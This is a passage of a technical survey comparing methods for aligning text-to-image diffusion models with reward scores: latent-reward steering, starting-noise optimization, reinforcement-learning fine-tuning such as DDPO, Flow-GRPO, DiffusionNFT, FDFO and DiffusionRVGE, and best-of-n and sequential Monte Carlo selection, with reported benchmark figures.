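Some methods could compute the reward's gradient with respect to the noisy latent but don't steer with it. LPO uses only LRM's scores, to pick pairs of latents for training the generator. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and uses its scores to keep the best of several candidate latents at each step, which is a form of search.

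Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, steer with the gradient. They add 32 trainable tokens that read the hidden layers of a frozen generator without changing its output, and train them to reproduce an ordinary reward model's rankings at every noise level. At noise level 0.8, where a latent is four-fifths noise, their best version matched human choices 68.3% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM, at most 58.0% for LRM and 50% for guessing. On the clean pictures, ImageReward reached 65.3% and HPSv3 74.8%. Beating ImageReward from such noisy latents is impressive, but the test latents were finished pictures with noise added, which may be easier to read than the latents a sampler passes through.

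Feng and colleagues steer sampling by scaling the reward gradient to the size of the sampler's own step. They apply it strongly early on, more weakly in the middle, and not at all at the end, where it can distort fine detail. With HPSv3 as the target on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, steering raised the score from 8.55 to 10.70. Training the generator on the same reward with ReFL or AlignProp gave 10.84 and 11.20, but lowered MUSIQ, a separate quality score, from 73.2 to 67.0 and 68.1, whereas steering raised it to 75.0. On ImageReward, steering raised the score only from 1.18 to 1.47, while ReFL reached 1.68. Both comparisons come from Feng and colleagues, and the rival methods might do better if tuned by their own developers.

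### Looking one step ahead

Kim's method, VaLoP, addresses the errors that remain at high noise. The denoised estimate is inaccurate when many different pictures are still possible. StitchVM, the learned value model Kim builds on, was trained on noised dataset images with an empty prompt. At high noise it therefore predicts the average reward of that dataset, not of the pictures this generator would make for this prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a guided step with either approach raised HPS v2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

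VaLoP first takes one ordinary sampler step from $z_t$ to a less noisy latent $z_s$, with $s = 0.6t$. It computes the value model's gradient there, $g_s$, and carries it back to the current latent:

$$g_t = g_s - (t-s)\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_s$$

The second term accounts for how the sampler step responds to a change in its starting point, and computing it requires one backward pass through the generator. If $s = t$, the term vanishes and the method reduces to steering with the value model directly. If $s = 0$, the lookahead extends to the denoised estimate, as in universal guidance. In an ablation with one random seed, the HPS v2 score was 0.358 without the lookahead, 0.365 with the lookahead but without the second term, and 0.382 with both. A faster version, VaLoP-Fast, replaces the backward pass with a small network trained to predict the second term.

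Kim guided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards HPS v2 at 1024 by 1024 pixels and also ran GenEval:

| Guidance | HPS v2 | GenEval | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.694 | – | – |
| Denoised estimate | 0.361 | 0.711 | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 0.647 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.726 | 30.4 | 24.6 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 0.702 | 15.4 | 18.6 |

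StitchVM's row looks like reward hacking, since the learned score rises while the images get more of the checkable facts wrong. VaLoP avoided this on the same generator and two others, but it isn't immune. When Kim used it to guide the same generator towards CLIP's measure of match to the prompt, the aesthetic score fell from 5.35 to 5.00 and PickScore also fell.

VaLoP has a stricter reward requirement than universal guidance because it needs a value model that works on the particular generator's latents, and StitchVM requires a separate one for each reward. Kim used existing value models for HPS v2, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. A user who wants a new objective for the next prompt has to train a value model first, which removes much of the flexibility that makes steering attractive. Universal guidance can use a new differentiable reward model immediately, but it is slower and,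 in Kim's tests, less accurate.

### Optimizing the starting noise

Because the plain flow sampler adds no noise along the way, a method can leave the sampling steps alone and search for better starting noise. It generates a complete picture, scores it, sends the gradient back to the starting noise $z_N$, changes the noise and starts again:

$$z_N \leftarrow z_N + \eta\left(\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_N}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{z_0}\, r(D(z_0))$$

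Here $\eta$ is the step size. The judge receives only finished pictures, which avoids the problem of half-made ones. But the factor $\partial z_0/\partial z_N$ is a matrix product over all $N$ steps, and long products of this kind weakened full-chain DRaFT. Unlike DRaFT, which could still train after dropping its longest products, noise optimization needs the full product because the gradient must pass through every step to reach the starting noise. Each optimization also improves only one picture. With a 50-step sampler and 50 rounds of optimization, that picture takes 2,500 generator calls and a backward pass through each.

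DOODL, from *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), reduces the memory this takes, though not the computation. It uses a sampler whose steps can be reversed exactly, so the backward pass can recompute the intermediate latents instead of storing them. In the paper's tests, DOODL beat guidance through the denoised estimate on both automatic measures and human ratings. The tests included complex prompts, a judge's aesthetic score and fine-grained classifiers that supplied visual concepts Stable Diffusion had not learned well.

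*ReNO* avoids the long chain by using generators that make a picture in one step, so each round needs one generator call and one backward pass. It runs 10 to 50 rounds against reward models such as ImageReward, taking 20 to 50 seconds per picture. Some scores on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, another test of objects and their attributes, rose by more than 20%. This is better evidence than most in this area, because GenEval's detector is a different kind of model from the reward models that ReNO optimized. The method only works with one-step generators.

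Optimization can also make the starting noise unlike random noise. For a 512 by 512 picture, Stable Diffusion's starting noise is a vector of 16,384 random numbers, and its length is almost always between 125 and 131. The generator has learned to handle only such vectors. If the optimizer moves to a vector of length 150, or to one with regular patterns, the output may be a strange image that scores well. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* identifies this as a critical problem for its method, DNO, and adds a penalty for noise that random sampling would be unlikely to produce.

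Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) doubt that a penalty is enough. In *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, they argue that noise has no meaningful structure, so an optimizer can always find meaningless patterns that the reward model scores highly. When they ran DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the target, PickScore rose from 0.218 to 0.289, while the LAION aesthetic score fell from 5.23 to 5.08. The fall is small, and HPS v2 and ImageReward rose slightly, so the result supports only a mild version of their claim.

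Their alternative optimizes the embedding of the empty prompt in the classifier-free guidance formula instead of the noise. It reached a PickScore of 0.315 and beat DNO on this and the three other scores. But the method also tries several candidates at every step and keeps the best, so the gains may not come entirely from optimizing the embedding. It also returns to scoring the denoised estimate, and it optimizes less in the early steps because the reward is unreliable then.

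### Who has to hold the judge's weights

DRaFT needs the judge's weights only during training, so anyone can run the aligned generator without the judge. Guidance and noise optimization compute a gradient for every picture, so whoever runs the generator also needs the judge's weights and enough memory to backpropagate through it. These methods don't work with a judge or generator available only through an API, because the gradient passes through both.

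Reward models that read noisy latents can let a user steer without the judge's weights. The registers of Feng and colleagues learn from an ordinary reward model's rankings, so a developer with only score access to a judge could in principle train them and publish the result. A user would then need only the registers and the generator. Because the registers would only approximate the judge, their errors would affect every picture, including errors that steering is likely to exploit.

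## Training on scores alone: DDPO, Flow-GRPO and finite differences

Neither DRaFT nor steering can use a judge that returns only a number, such as an image's file size after JPEG compression. Captions rarely mention file size, so prompts can't reliably produce small files, but a program can measure it instantly. Black et al. (2023) used it as a reward in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce small files, and the model learned to drop backgrounds and smooth what remained. When they reversed the reward, it learned to add fine noise and sharp edges.

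Training on scores alone lets a generator optimize anything a program can compute, such as the number of cars, the spelling on a sign or the output of a model behind an API. Clark and colleagues had to write a differentiable version of JPEG to train on file size, and their detector reward used summed confidences instead of a count. A method that needs only the score can use the actual file size and count. The reward model can also be large, because no backward pass runs through it. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, add that developers often want vague qualities, such as nicer composition or more expressive lighting, that nobody can write as a loss function. Developers have to pick measurable stand-ins, and reinforcement learning can in principle optimize any of them.

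Training on scores alone takes many reward queries. A single score doesn't indicate which part of the picture affected it, so these methods estimate this by comparing many pictures.

### How DDPO turns a score into an update

DDPO needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian distribution:

$$z_{i-1} = \mu_\theta(z_i) + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The network determines the mean $\mu_\theta(z_i)$, the sampler fixes the spread $\sigma_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is fresh noise. The probability of a whole path from pure noise to finished latent is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which has an exact formula.

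The goal is to raise the average reward over all paths. A given path always ends in the same picture with the same reward, whatever the generator's weights are. When the weights change, only the probability of the path changes. Differentiating the average therefore means differentiating the probabilities, and since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the result is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{i-1}\mid z_i)\right]$$

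The reward $r(x)$ appears only as a number that multiplies the sum, and no step of the derivation differentiates it. For a Gaussian step, the other factor is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{i-1}\mid z_i) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(z_i)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\epsilon_i$$

If the picture scored well, training moves the mean towards the noise that the sampler happened to add, which makes the same random step more likely next time. The derivative involves one network call at a time, so training avoids the long matrix products that caused problems in full-chain DRaFT.

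Subtracting a constant from every reward reduces the noise in this estimate without changing its average, because the log-probability gradients average to zero. If every picture scores between 5 and 6, raw scores reinforce every path almost equally. If the average score of 5.5 is subtracted first, pictures that score below it count against the paths that produced them. Later methods rely heavily on this subtraction.

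Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which retrains the generator on its own pictures with the ordinary denoising loss, giving high-scoring pictures more weight. That loss is only a bound on the probability of a finished picture, so they say the method optimizes the reward "only very approximately". DDPO reached higher rewards for the same number of queries on both file-size tasks and on the LAION aesthetic predictor. A variant that reuses each batch of pictures for several updates did slightly better. It corrects for the outdated batch by multiplying each term by $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, the denoising step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the picture. It clips this ratio to limit how much one batch can change the model.

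Nothing in DDPO keeps the model near the original. Aesthetic training turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings, and Black and colleagues left over-optimization to future work. DPOK, which Ying Fan and colleagues developed at the same time, uses the same kind of gradient but adds a KL penalty. For two Gaussian steps with the same spread, the penalty is simple to compute:

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \frac{\|\mu_\theta(z_i)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(z_i)\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

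Here $\mu_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model's mean. According to Black and colleagues, DPOK used a single preference-based reward and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, whereas DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

### Adding randomness to a flow model

The plain flow sampler adds no noise, so its steps have no random turns to reinforce. Flow-GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces each step with a noisy one that leaves the distribution of latents at every noise level unchanged:

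$$z_{i-1} = z_i - h_i\left(v_\theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma\sqrt{h_i}\,\epsilon_i,\qquad \hat\epsilon = z_i + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the latent. Each step removes slightly more of that noise than the plain sampler would, then adds fresh noise to make up for it. This makes each step a Gaussian draw, as in DDPO, so the same derivation applies.

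Flow-GRPO sets the noise strength to $\sigma = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$. At $a = 0.1$ the pictures varied too little and training slowed. Values between 0.7 and 1.0 worked equally well, and much larger values ruined the pictures so badly that the reward fell to zero. This schedule has the same shape as the memoryless one in Adjoint Matching, at about half the strength. Flow-GRPO also uses the KL penalty, but it isn't covered by the proof that a penalized model reaches the alignment target and can then drop the noise.

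Training with 10 sampler steps instead of 40 was more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward. Liu and colleagues explain that the 10-step pictures work for training, although their colours are shifted and their details blurred, because the method depends only on which pictures are better than others.

McAllister and colleagues describe DanceGRPO, also from 2025, as using the same approach. Both methods add noise to a flow sampler and normalize the scores within a group.

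### Comparing pictures within a group

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that researchers first used on language models. In Flow-GRPO, each group consists of 24 pictures for the same prompt. Each picture's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage replaces the raw reward in the update, and every sampling step of a picture receives the same one.

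Suppose the prompt asks for three cars, the judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and 9 of the 24 pictures pass. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. If only one picture passes, its advantage is about +4.80 and each failure's is about −0.21, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 24 fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The same happens when all 24 pass, but then the model has little left to learn.

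Whole groups fail more often on harder prompts. If each picture has a 5% chance of success, 29% of groups contain no successful picture, and if the chance is 1%, 79% contain none. Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching their prompts, as judged from a vision-language model's descriptions, and the original model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike". They argue that training on this prompt alone would probably never have improved the results, and that they improved because the model learned from easier prompts in the same run.

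Partial credit also helps. When a prompt asks for three cars, Liu and colleagues' counting reward gives 2/3 for two cars and 1/3 for one. If 16 of the 24 pictures show two cars and the other 8 show one, the advantages are +0.71 and −1.41, so the update favours two cars over one, which is closer to the correct count. Liu and colleagues also chose the mix of training prompts based on the original model's accuracy. Prompts about position, where it scored only 24%, made up the largest share, and they left out prompts for a single object, where it scored 98%.

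Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the score differences within a group. A group whose PickScores differ by 0.01 produces advantages as large as a group whose scores differ by 1, even if the smaller differences are mostly reward model error.

The older alternative to a group is a critic, a second network that predicts the average score from the prompt and the current latent. Training then compares each picture with this prediction instead of with 23 others. The value models that Kim used for steering are critics. A critic could also help with credit assignment, since a fall in the predicted score between two steps shows roughly when sampling lost the third car. But it takes up memory, and it has to learn to predict scores from noisy latents, which is hard early in sampling. Liu and colleagues chose GRPO because it needs no critic.

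### What Flow-GRPO achieved

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval accuracy rose from 50% to 95% for counting and from 24% to 99% for position. In the text task, where the prompt asks for a sign with given words, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. All these runs used the KL penalty.

The detector that supplied the training reward also graded the GenEval test, so the scores could include images that satisfy the detector without matching the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, where overall accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. They also trained on prompts for two to four objects and tested on five or six, where accuracy rose from 13% to 48%. Both tests used the same detector, but they show that the improvement extended beyond the training prompts. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations nearly doubled, from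 0.285 to 0.545. The score for numbers rose only from 0.593 to 0.675, and the score for textures fell slightly. The model therefore got better at counting, but probably by less than its GenEval scores suggest.

Liu and colleagues also tried other update rules on the same groups of pictures, such as training only on the best picture in each group or on the best and worst as a preference pair. Flow-GRPO beat them all on GenEval and PickScore, but its training took a lot of compute. It ran on 24 A800 GPUs, and Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, put the GenEval run at more than 5,000 iterations.

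### Contrasting good and bad pictures

Zheng and colleagues object to treating the sampling steps as a chain of random decisions, because this ties training to one kind of noisy sampler and requires storing every latent along the way. Their method, DiffusionNFT, needs only finished pictures and their scores. It adds noise to the pictures and trains on them much as in ordinary flow-model training.

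The method first converts each score to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. A picture with the average score for its prompt gets 0.5, better ones get more and worse ones less. It then takes the finished latent $z_0$, mixes in noise $\epsilon$ at a random level, and minimizes

$$r\,\|v^+ - (\epsilon - z_0)\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - (\epsilon - z_0)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon - z_0$ is the velocity that ordinary training would teach, and

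$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity of the model that made the pictures, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. The two branches are mirror images, so expanding the squares shows what the loss does. For a single picture, the best new velocity is

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,\big(\epsilon - z_0 - v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

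Training moves the velocity towards the picture when $r = 1$ and away from it when $r = 0$, and leaves it unchanged when $r = 0.5$. A network trained on many pictures learns the average of these corrections. Without the part of the loss that moves the velocity away from bad pictures, the rewards collapsed almost at once.

DiffusionNFT's training no longer depends on the sampler, so it can use the plain one. This helped most on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Zheng and colleagues also switched off classifier-free guidance, which normally requires a second network call at each step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.63 on GenEval with guidance and 0.24 without it. DiffusionNFT raised the score without guidance to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations. They report that it trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO across four tasks.

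### A direction from two similar pictures

McAllister and colleagues criticize Flow-GRPO for its noisy updates. When an image scores well, training reinforces every random change made while generating it, including those that had nothing to do with the score. They estimate that nearly half of the individual step updates may lower the reward. Most of the change in the model is then random drift, which they blame for sudden changes of style and for the grid patterns that appear in long runs.

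Their method, finite difference flow optimization (FDFO), compares two similar pictures instead. Both begin with the same starting noise, and the sampler adds slightly different random noise along the way, so the pictures share a layout but differ in some details. The update direction is the difference between the finished latents, multiplied by the difference between the scores:

$$g = \frac{\big(r(x') - r(x)\big)\,(z_0' - z_0)}{\|z_0' - z_0\|^2}$$

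The finite-difference estimate $g$ always points from the worse picture to the better one, whichever comes first in the formula. If the reward is smooth and the pictures are close, $r(x') - r(x)$ is approximately $\nabla r\cdot(z_0' - z_0)$, where $\nabla r$ is the gradient with respect to the latent. The product $\nabla r\cdot g$ is then a square divided by a positive number, so $g$ never points against the true gradient. The estimate is crude, but it takes only two reward queries. Its direction depends only on the sign of the reward difference, so the method can also use a person's choices between pictures.

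Training then shifts the velocity at every step of both paths towards $g$. This assumes that a change made partway through sampling appears in roughly the same form in the finished image. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples exist, but argue that diffusion models behave this way well enough in practice.

The FDFO experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, on a vision-language model's judgment of whether the picture matches the prompt, and on both together. With the combined reward, FDFO reached the reward level used for comparison 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 training steps and 5 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 10. Its pictures also showed none of the grid patterns. However, the tests switched off Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues introduced to prevent such damage. In long runs, FDFO's pictures peaked in quality at around 200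 epochs, then became oversaturated and less varied. At equal reward, FDFO lost about as much variety as Flow-GRPO.

Some of the improvement comes from a better sampler and not from the pairs. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds an amount of noise that doesn't quite match the noise level it reports to the network. FDFO's overshoots to a lower noise level and then adds exactly enough noise to land on the intended one. McAllister and colleagues tested the changes one at a time, using an independent benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts:

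| Version | After 200 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| + new sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| + score differences | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| + same starting noise | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| + more prompts per epoch (full FDFO) | 82.13 | 84.25 |

The new sampler accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain in the best score. Score differences mainly speed up training, which still matters a great deal when each epoch requires hundreds of images.

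### Why similar pictures fail on a pass/fail reward

FDFO depends on two similar pictures getting different scores. With PickScore they nearly always do, since any change in the reflections on a car moves the score a little. But suppose the judge counts cars, and the starting noise leads to a street with two. The sampler's small random changes might alter the paintwork or shift a lamp post, but both pictures still have two cars and both fail. The score difference is zero, which makes $g$ zero, so the pair has no effect on training. Pairs are useful only if the starting noise is near the boundary, where a slight change can add or remove a car.

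A group of independent pictures can include both passes and failures. If 9 out of 24 pass, a random pair has a 49% chance of including one of each. This is why DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT can train on pass/fail rewards, even though comparing similar pictures gives them no information.

Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, build on both ideas. Their method collects a set of finished latents $z_j$ with scores $r_j$, subtracts the averages $\bar z$ and $\bar r$, and fits a line through the differences:

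$$\hat u = \arg\min_u \sum_j \frac{\big[(r_j - \bar r) - u\cdot(z_j - \bar z)\big]^2}{\|z_j - \bar z\|^2} + \lambda\|u\|^2$$

The vector $\hat u$ is the direction in which the scores rise across the set. A latent contains tens of thousands of numbers, but the set has only a couple of dozen pictures, so many directions fit equally well. The $\lambda$ term selects a small one. Finding $\hat u$ requires solving only as many equations as there are pictures. Training then changes the velocity at each noise level so that the latent shifts along $\hat u$. Unlike FDFO, which treats every pair separately, the regression accounts for overlap between the differences.

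There is a theoretical reason to do this. By Kim's identity, used earlier for steering, the gradient of the expected reward depends on how the reward varies together with the finished latent. Wang and Pang use this relation to show that, with unlimited samples from the same noisy latent, the regression direction never points against that gradient. With real samples the agreement is weak. On a partly trained model, the cosine between their PickScore directions and the gradient through the sampler averaged 0.107, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A regression on the noisy latents reached only 0.009.

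How similar the pictures in the set should be depends on the reward. For PickScore, DiffusionRVGE uses pictures that branch off from one path with a little added noise. For GenEval, it makes 24 pictures per prompt from independent starting noises and corrects the six with the lowest scores, fitting the regression for each on the other 23 pictures. In the three-car example, a failing picture's set has 9 passes and 14 failures. The passes score 0.61 above the average and the failures 0.39 below it, so the regression captures whatever distinguishes the latents with three cars, and training pushes the failing picture's path in that direction. If all the pictures fail, $\hat u$ is zero, just as the advantages are in Flow-GRPO. The theory covers only pictures that share a noisy latent, so the evidence for using independent noises is mainly experimental.

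The experiments support the switch in both directions:

- On GenEval, the independent version reached 0.92 after 28 GPU-hours. Versions that used similar pictures reached 0.84 and 0.85 with larger amounts of added noise, and with the small amount that suits PickScore, the score collapsed to about 0.30 by the 40th update. One of the larger amounts later fell back to 0.76 after 72 GPU-hours, when the independent version stood at 0.94.
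- On PickScore, similar pictures did better. After 112 GPU-hours they reached 23.78, compared with 23.18 for independent ones. (These papers report PickScore on a scale where typical values are around 22, not 0.22 as in the noise-optimization results.)
- On text accuracy, which gives part marks for each correct letter, both reached 0.97 by the 40th update, but similar pictures took 6.8 GPU-hours and independent ones 12.3.

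The GenEval result is good evidence that comparing similar pictures works poorly with pass/fail rewards, even with the partial credit used in GenEval training. It doesn't test FDFO directly, because Wang and Pang ran FDFO only on PickScore. FDFO took 109.3 GPU-hours to reach a PickScore of 23.20, and DiffusionRVGE took 14.3.

Correcting only the worst pictures also helped. After 28 GPU-hours on GenEval, training on the six worst of 24 pictures gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for six random ones, 0.86 for all 24 and 0.75 for the six best. If the prompt asks for three cars, a picture that already has three gains little from a correction.

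### Costs and damage

Wang and Pang timed DiffusionRVGE and DiffusionNFT on the same eight A800 GPUs. DiffusionRVGE took 22.8 GPU-hours to reach 0.90 on GenEval, and DiffusionNFT took 102.0. They took 4.1 and 25.6 GPU-hours, respectively, to reach a text accuracy of 0.95, and 38.2 and 98.5 to reach a PickScore of 23.50. Wang and Pang ran DiffusionNFT from its official code, but developers usually tune their own method better than its rivals, so the true gaps may be smaller.

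The next table shows what happened to the other scores when each method trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a single reward. Wang and Pang took the figures for Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT from earlier publications and presented them with their own. None of these runs trained on ImageReward.

| Method | Trained on | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
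| Original, no guidance | – | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 0.74 |
| DiffusionNFT | GenEval | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.68 |
| DiffusionRVGE | GenEval | 0.98 | 0.48 | 21.94 | 0.77 |
| Flow-GRPO | Text | 0.66 | 0.96 | 21.94 | 0.31 |
| DiffusionNFT | Text | 0.54 | 0.97 | 21.63 | 0.37 |
| DiffusionRVGE | Text | 0.15 | 0.98 | 20.32 | −0.93 |
| Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 0.54 | 0.60 | 23.62 | 1.17 |
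| DiffusionNFT | PickScore | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.03 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionRVGE | PickScore | 0.65 | 0.63 | 23.99 | 1.38 |

Whether GenEval training lowered text accuracy depends on the baseline. DiffusionNFT and DiffusionRVGE work without classifier-free guidance, so their models started with a text accuracy of 0.12, and the training raised it to 0.36 or 0.48. The original model with its usual guidance scores 0.59, so someone who replaced it with one of these models would lose accuracy. Flow-GRPO's released GenEval model, which keeps the guidance, reaches 0.95 on GenEval and 0.66 on text, so the loss isn't inevitable.

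DiffusionRVGE's text run is clearly reward hacking. Its GenEval score and ImageReward ended below even those of the original model without guidance. Wang and Pang found that it often replaced the requested scene with large letters on a flat background, which are easier to read, because the reward did not measure the scene. DiffusionRVGE learned the fastest of the methods and also did the most damage, after only 19.5 GPU-hours.

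Wang and Pang repaired most of this by adding PickScore and two other learned scorers to the text reward as a minimum standard of quality. Text accuracy reached 0.97 and ImageReward recovered to 0.87, but GenEval stayed at 0.51. Training seems to preserve an ability only if the reward measures it in some way. Measuring several abilities is easier with scores than with gradients, because a developer can add a count, a spelling check and a preference score together.

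DiffusionNFT and DiffusionRVGE were each trained on five rewards at once: GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, HPS v2.1 and a CLIP measure of match to the prompt. DiffusionNFT reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text accuracy and 23.80 on PickScore. DiffusionRVGE reached 0.94, 0.92 and 23.82 in 404 GPU-hours, and Wang and Pang estimate that DiffusionNFT needed at least 2,000. The ImageReward score rose from 0.85 to 1.49 with DiffusionNFT and 1.55 with DiffusionRVGE, although neither was trained on it. ImageReward was trained on human choices, much as PickScore was, so it may miss the same flaws, and a gain on both is weaker evidence than a gain on two independent measures.

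## Choosing images by score: seed search and sequential Monte Carlo

Someone who needs one good picture of three cars can generate ten from different random seeds (a seed fixes the noise used in sampling), score them and keep the best. This requires no training or gradients, and it works even if users can only send prompts to the generator and receive pictures.

Selection, like guidance, lets a user change the reward function from one prompt to the next, but it also works with reward functions that provide no gradient. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, give this as a reason to prefer selection. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, apply it to reward sources such as a vision-language model behind an API. However, every picture requires extra generation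 and extra reward queries.

### Best of n

Suppose each picture has a probability $p$ of passing a check for three cars. If the seeds are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ pictures passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a pass rate of 20%, ten seeds give a chance of about 89%. The number of seeds needed grows quickly as the pass rate falls:

| Pass rate per picture | Seeds for a 90% chance of a pass | Average seeds when stopping at the first pass |
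|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 5 |
| 5% | 45 | 20 |
| 1% | 230 | 100 |

Each seed costs one full generation and one reward query.

Best-of-n needs only a ranking of finished pictures, which is less than any of the training or steering methods above require. Doubling every score or replacing the scores with ranks doesn't change which picture comes first. The judge never has to assess an unfinished picture, and it could be a person choosing among the pictures from different seeds.

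Best-of-$n$ selection can only return one of the $n$ images the generator made, so choosing the best of ten can make any kind of image at most ten times as common. This limits both how much selection can distort the output and how much it can help. The model that DDPO started from never produced a dolphin riding a bike, and trying ten or a hundred seeds would probably not have helped.

A judge's errors matter more when good pictures are rare. Suppose a car-counting program wrongly passes 10% of the bad pictures and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. If 20% of the pictures are good, then 18% of all pictures are good and pass, while 8% are bad and pass, so 69% of the passing pictures are good. Trying more seeds makes it likelier that something passes but doesn't change the 69%. If only 1% of the pictures are good, only 8% of the passing pictures are good, so most of the pictures that pass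 in a long search on a hard prompt are bad.

### Searching the starting noise

For the plain flow sampler, choosing a seed means choosing the starting noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compare three ways to look for good noise:

- **Random search** is best-of-n.
- **Zero-order search** starts from one noise vector, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, generates a full picture from each and moves to the best. It then repeats this from the new position.
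- **Search over paths** runs several samples partway, adds different fresh noise to each, denoises them a little further and keeps those whose denoised estimates score highest.

Zero-order search still needs only a ranking of finished images, but the user must be able to set the starting noise exactly. An API that accepts only a prompt and a seed doesn't allow that.

Ma and colleagues ran random search on FLUX.1-dev with 2,880 generator calls per prompt. At 30 calls per image, this produced 96 candidates, and each scorer in use rated every candidate once. They also had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, grade the winning images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt.

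| Scorer used to choose | LAION aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The three scorers use very different scales, so the method in the last row averages each picture's rank under them instead of its scores. It received the best Gemini grade, which is good evidence that a ranking is enough for choosing images. It also took 288 scorer evaluations per prompt.

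Choosing images by either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. They argue that it does less damage than over-training, because the generator hasn't changed and every candidate is still a picture it would normally make. The small losses in the table are consistent with this. However, when they used a classifier's confidence to select pictures on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, the results became much less varied.

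Zero-order search and search over paths usually reached slightly lower scores than random search on FLUX. Both stay close to their starting points, which preserved variety better on ImageNet but made scores rise more slowly. Ma and colleagues also tried optimizing the starting noise with the reward's true gradient on ImageNet, and found no significant advantage over zero-order search despite the extra computation.

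Search can make up for a smaller generator. PixArt-Σ, a much smaller model than FLUX, received a Gemini grade of 85.62 after a search that used roughly a tenth of the computation needed for one FLUX image. The single FLUX image received 84.29.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) applies older search algorithms to the sampling process. It acknowledges that its results could serve as adversarial examples (pictures that fool the judge) and suggests training more robust judges on them.

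### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Best-of-n finishes every picture, including those that were clearly going wrong halfway through. Sequential Monte Carlo, a general technique for sampling from a distribution that is hard to reach directly, abandons such pictures early and copies the promising ones. It works like this:

1. Start $k$ samples from different noise and run them in parallel, with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step.
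2. At a chosen step, compute the denoised estimate of each sample, decode it and score it.
3. Give sample $j$ the weight $w_j = e^{\lambda r_j}$, where $r_j$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of selection.
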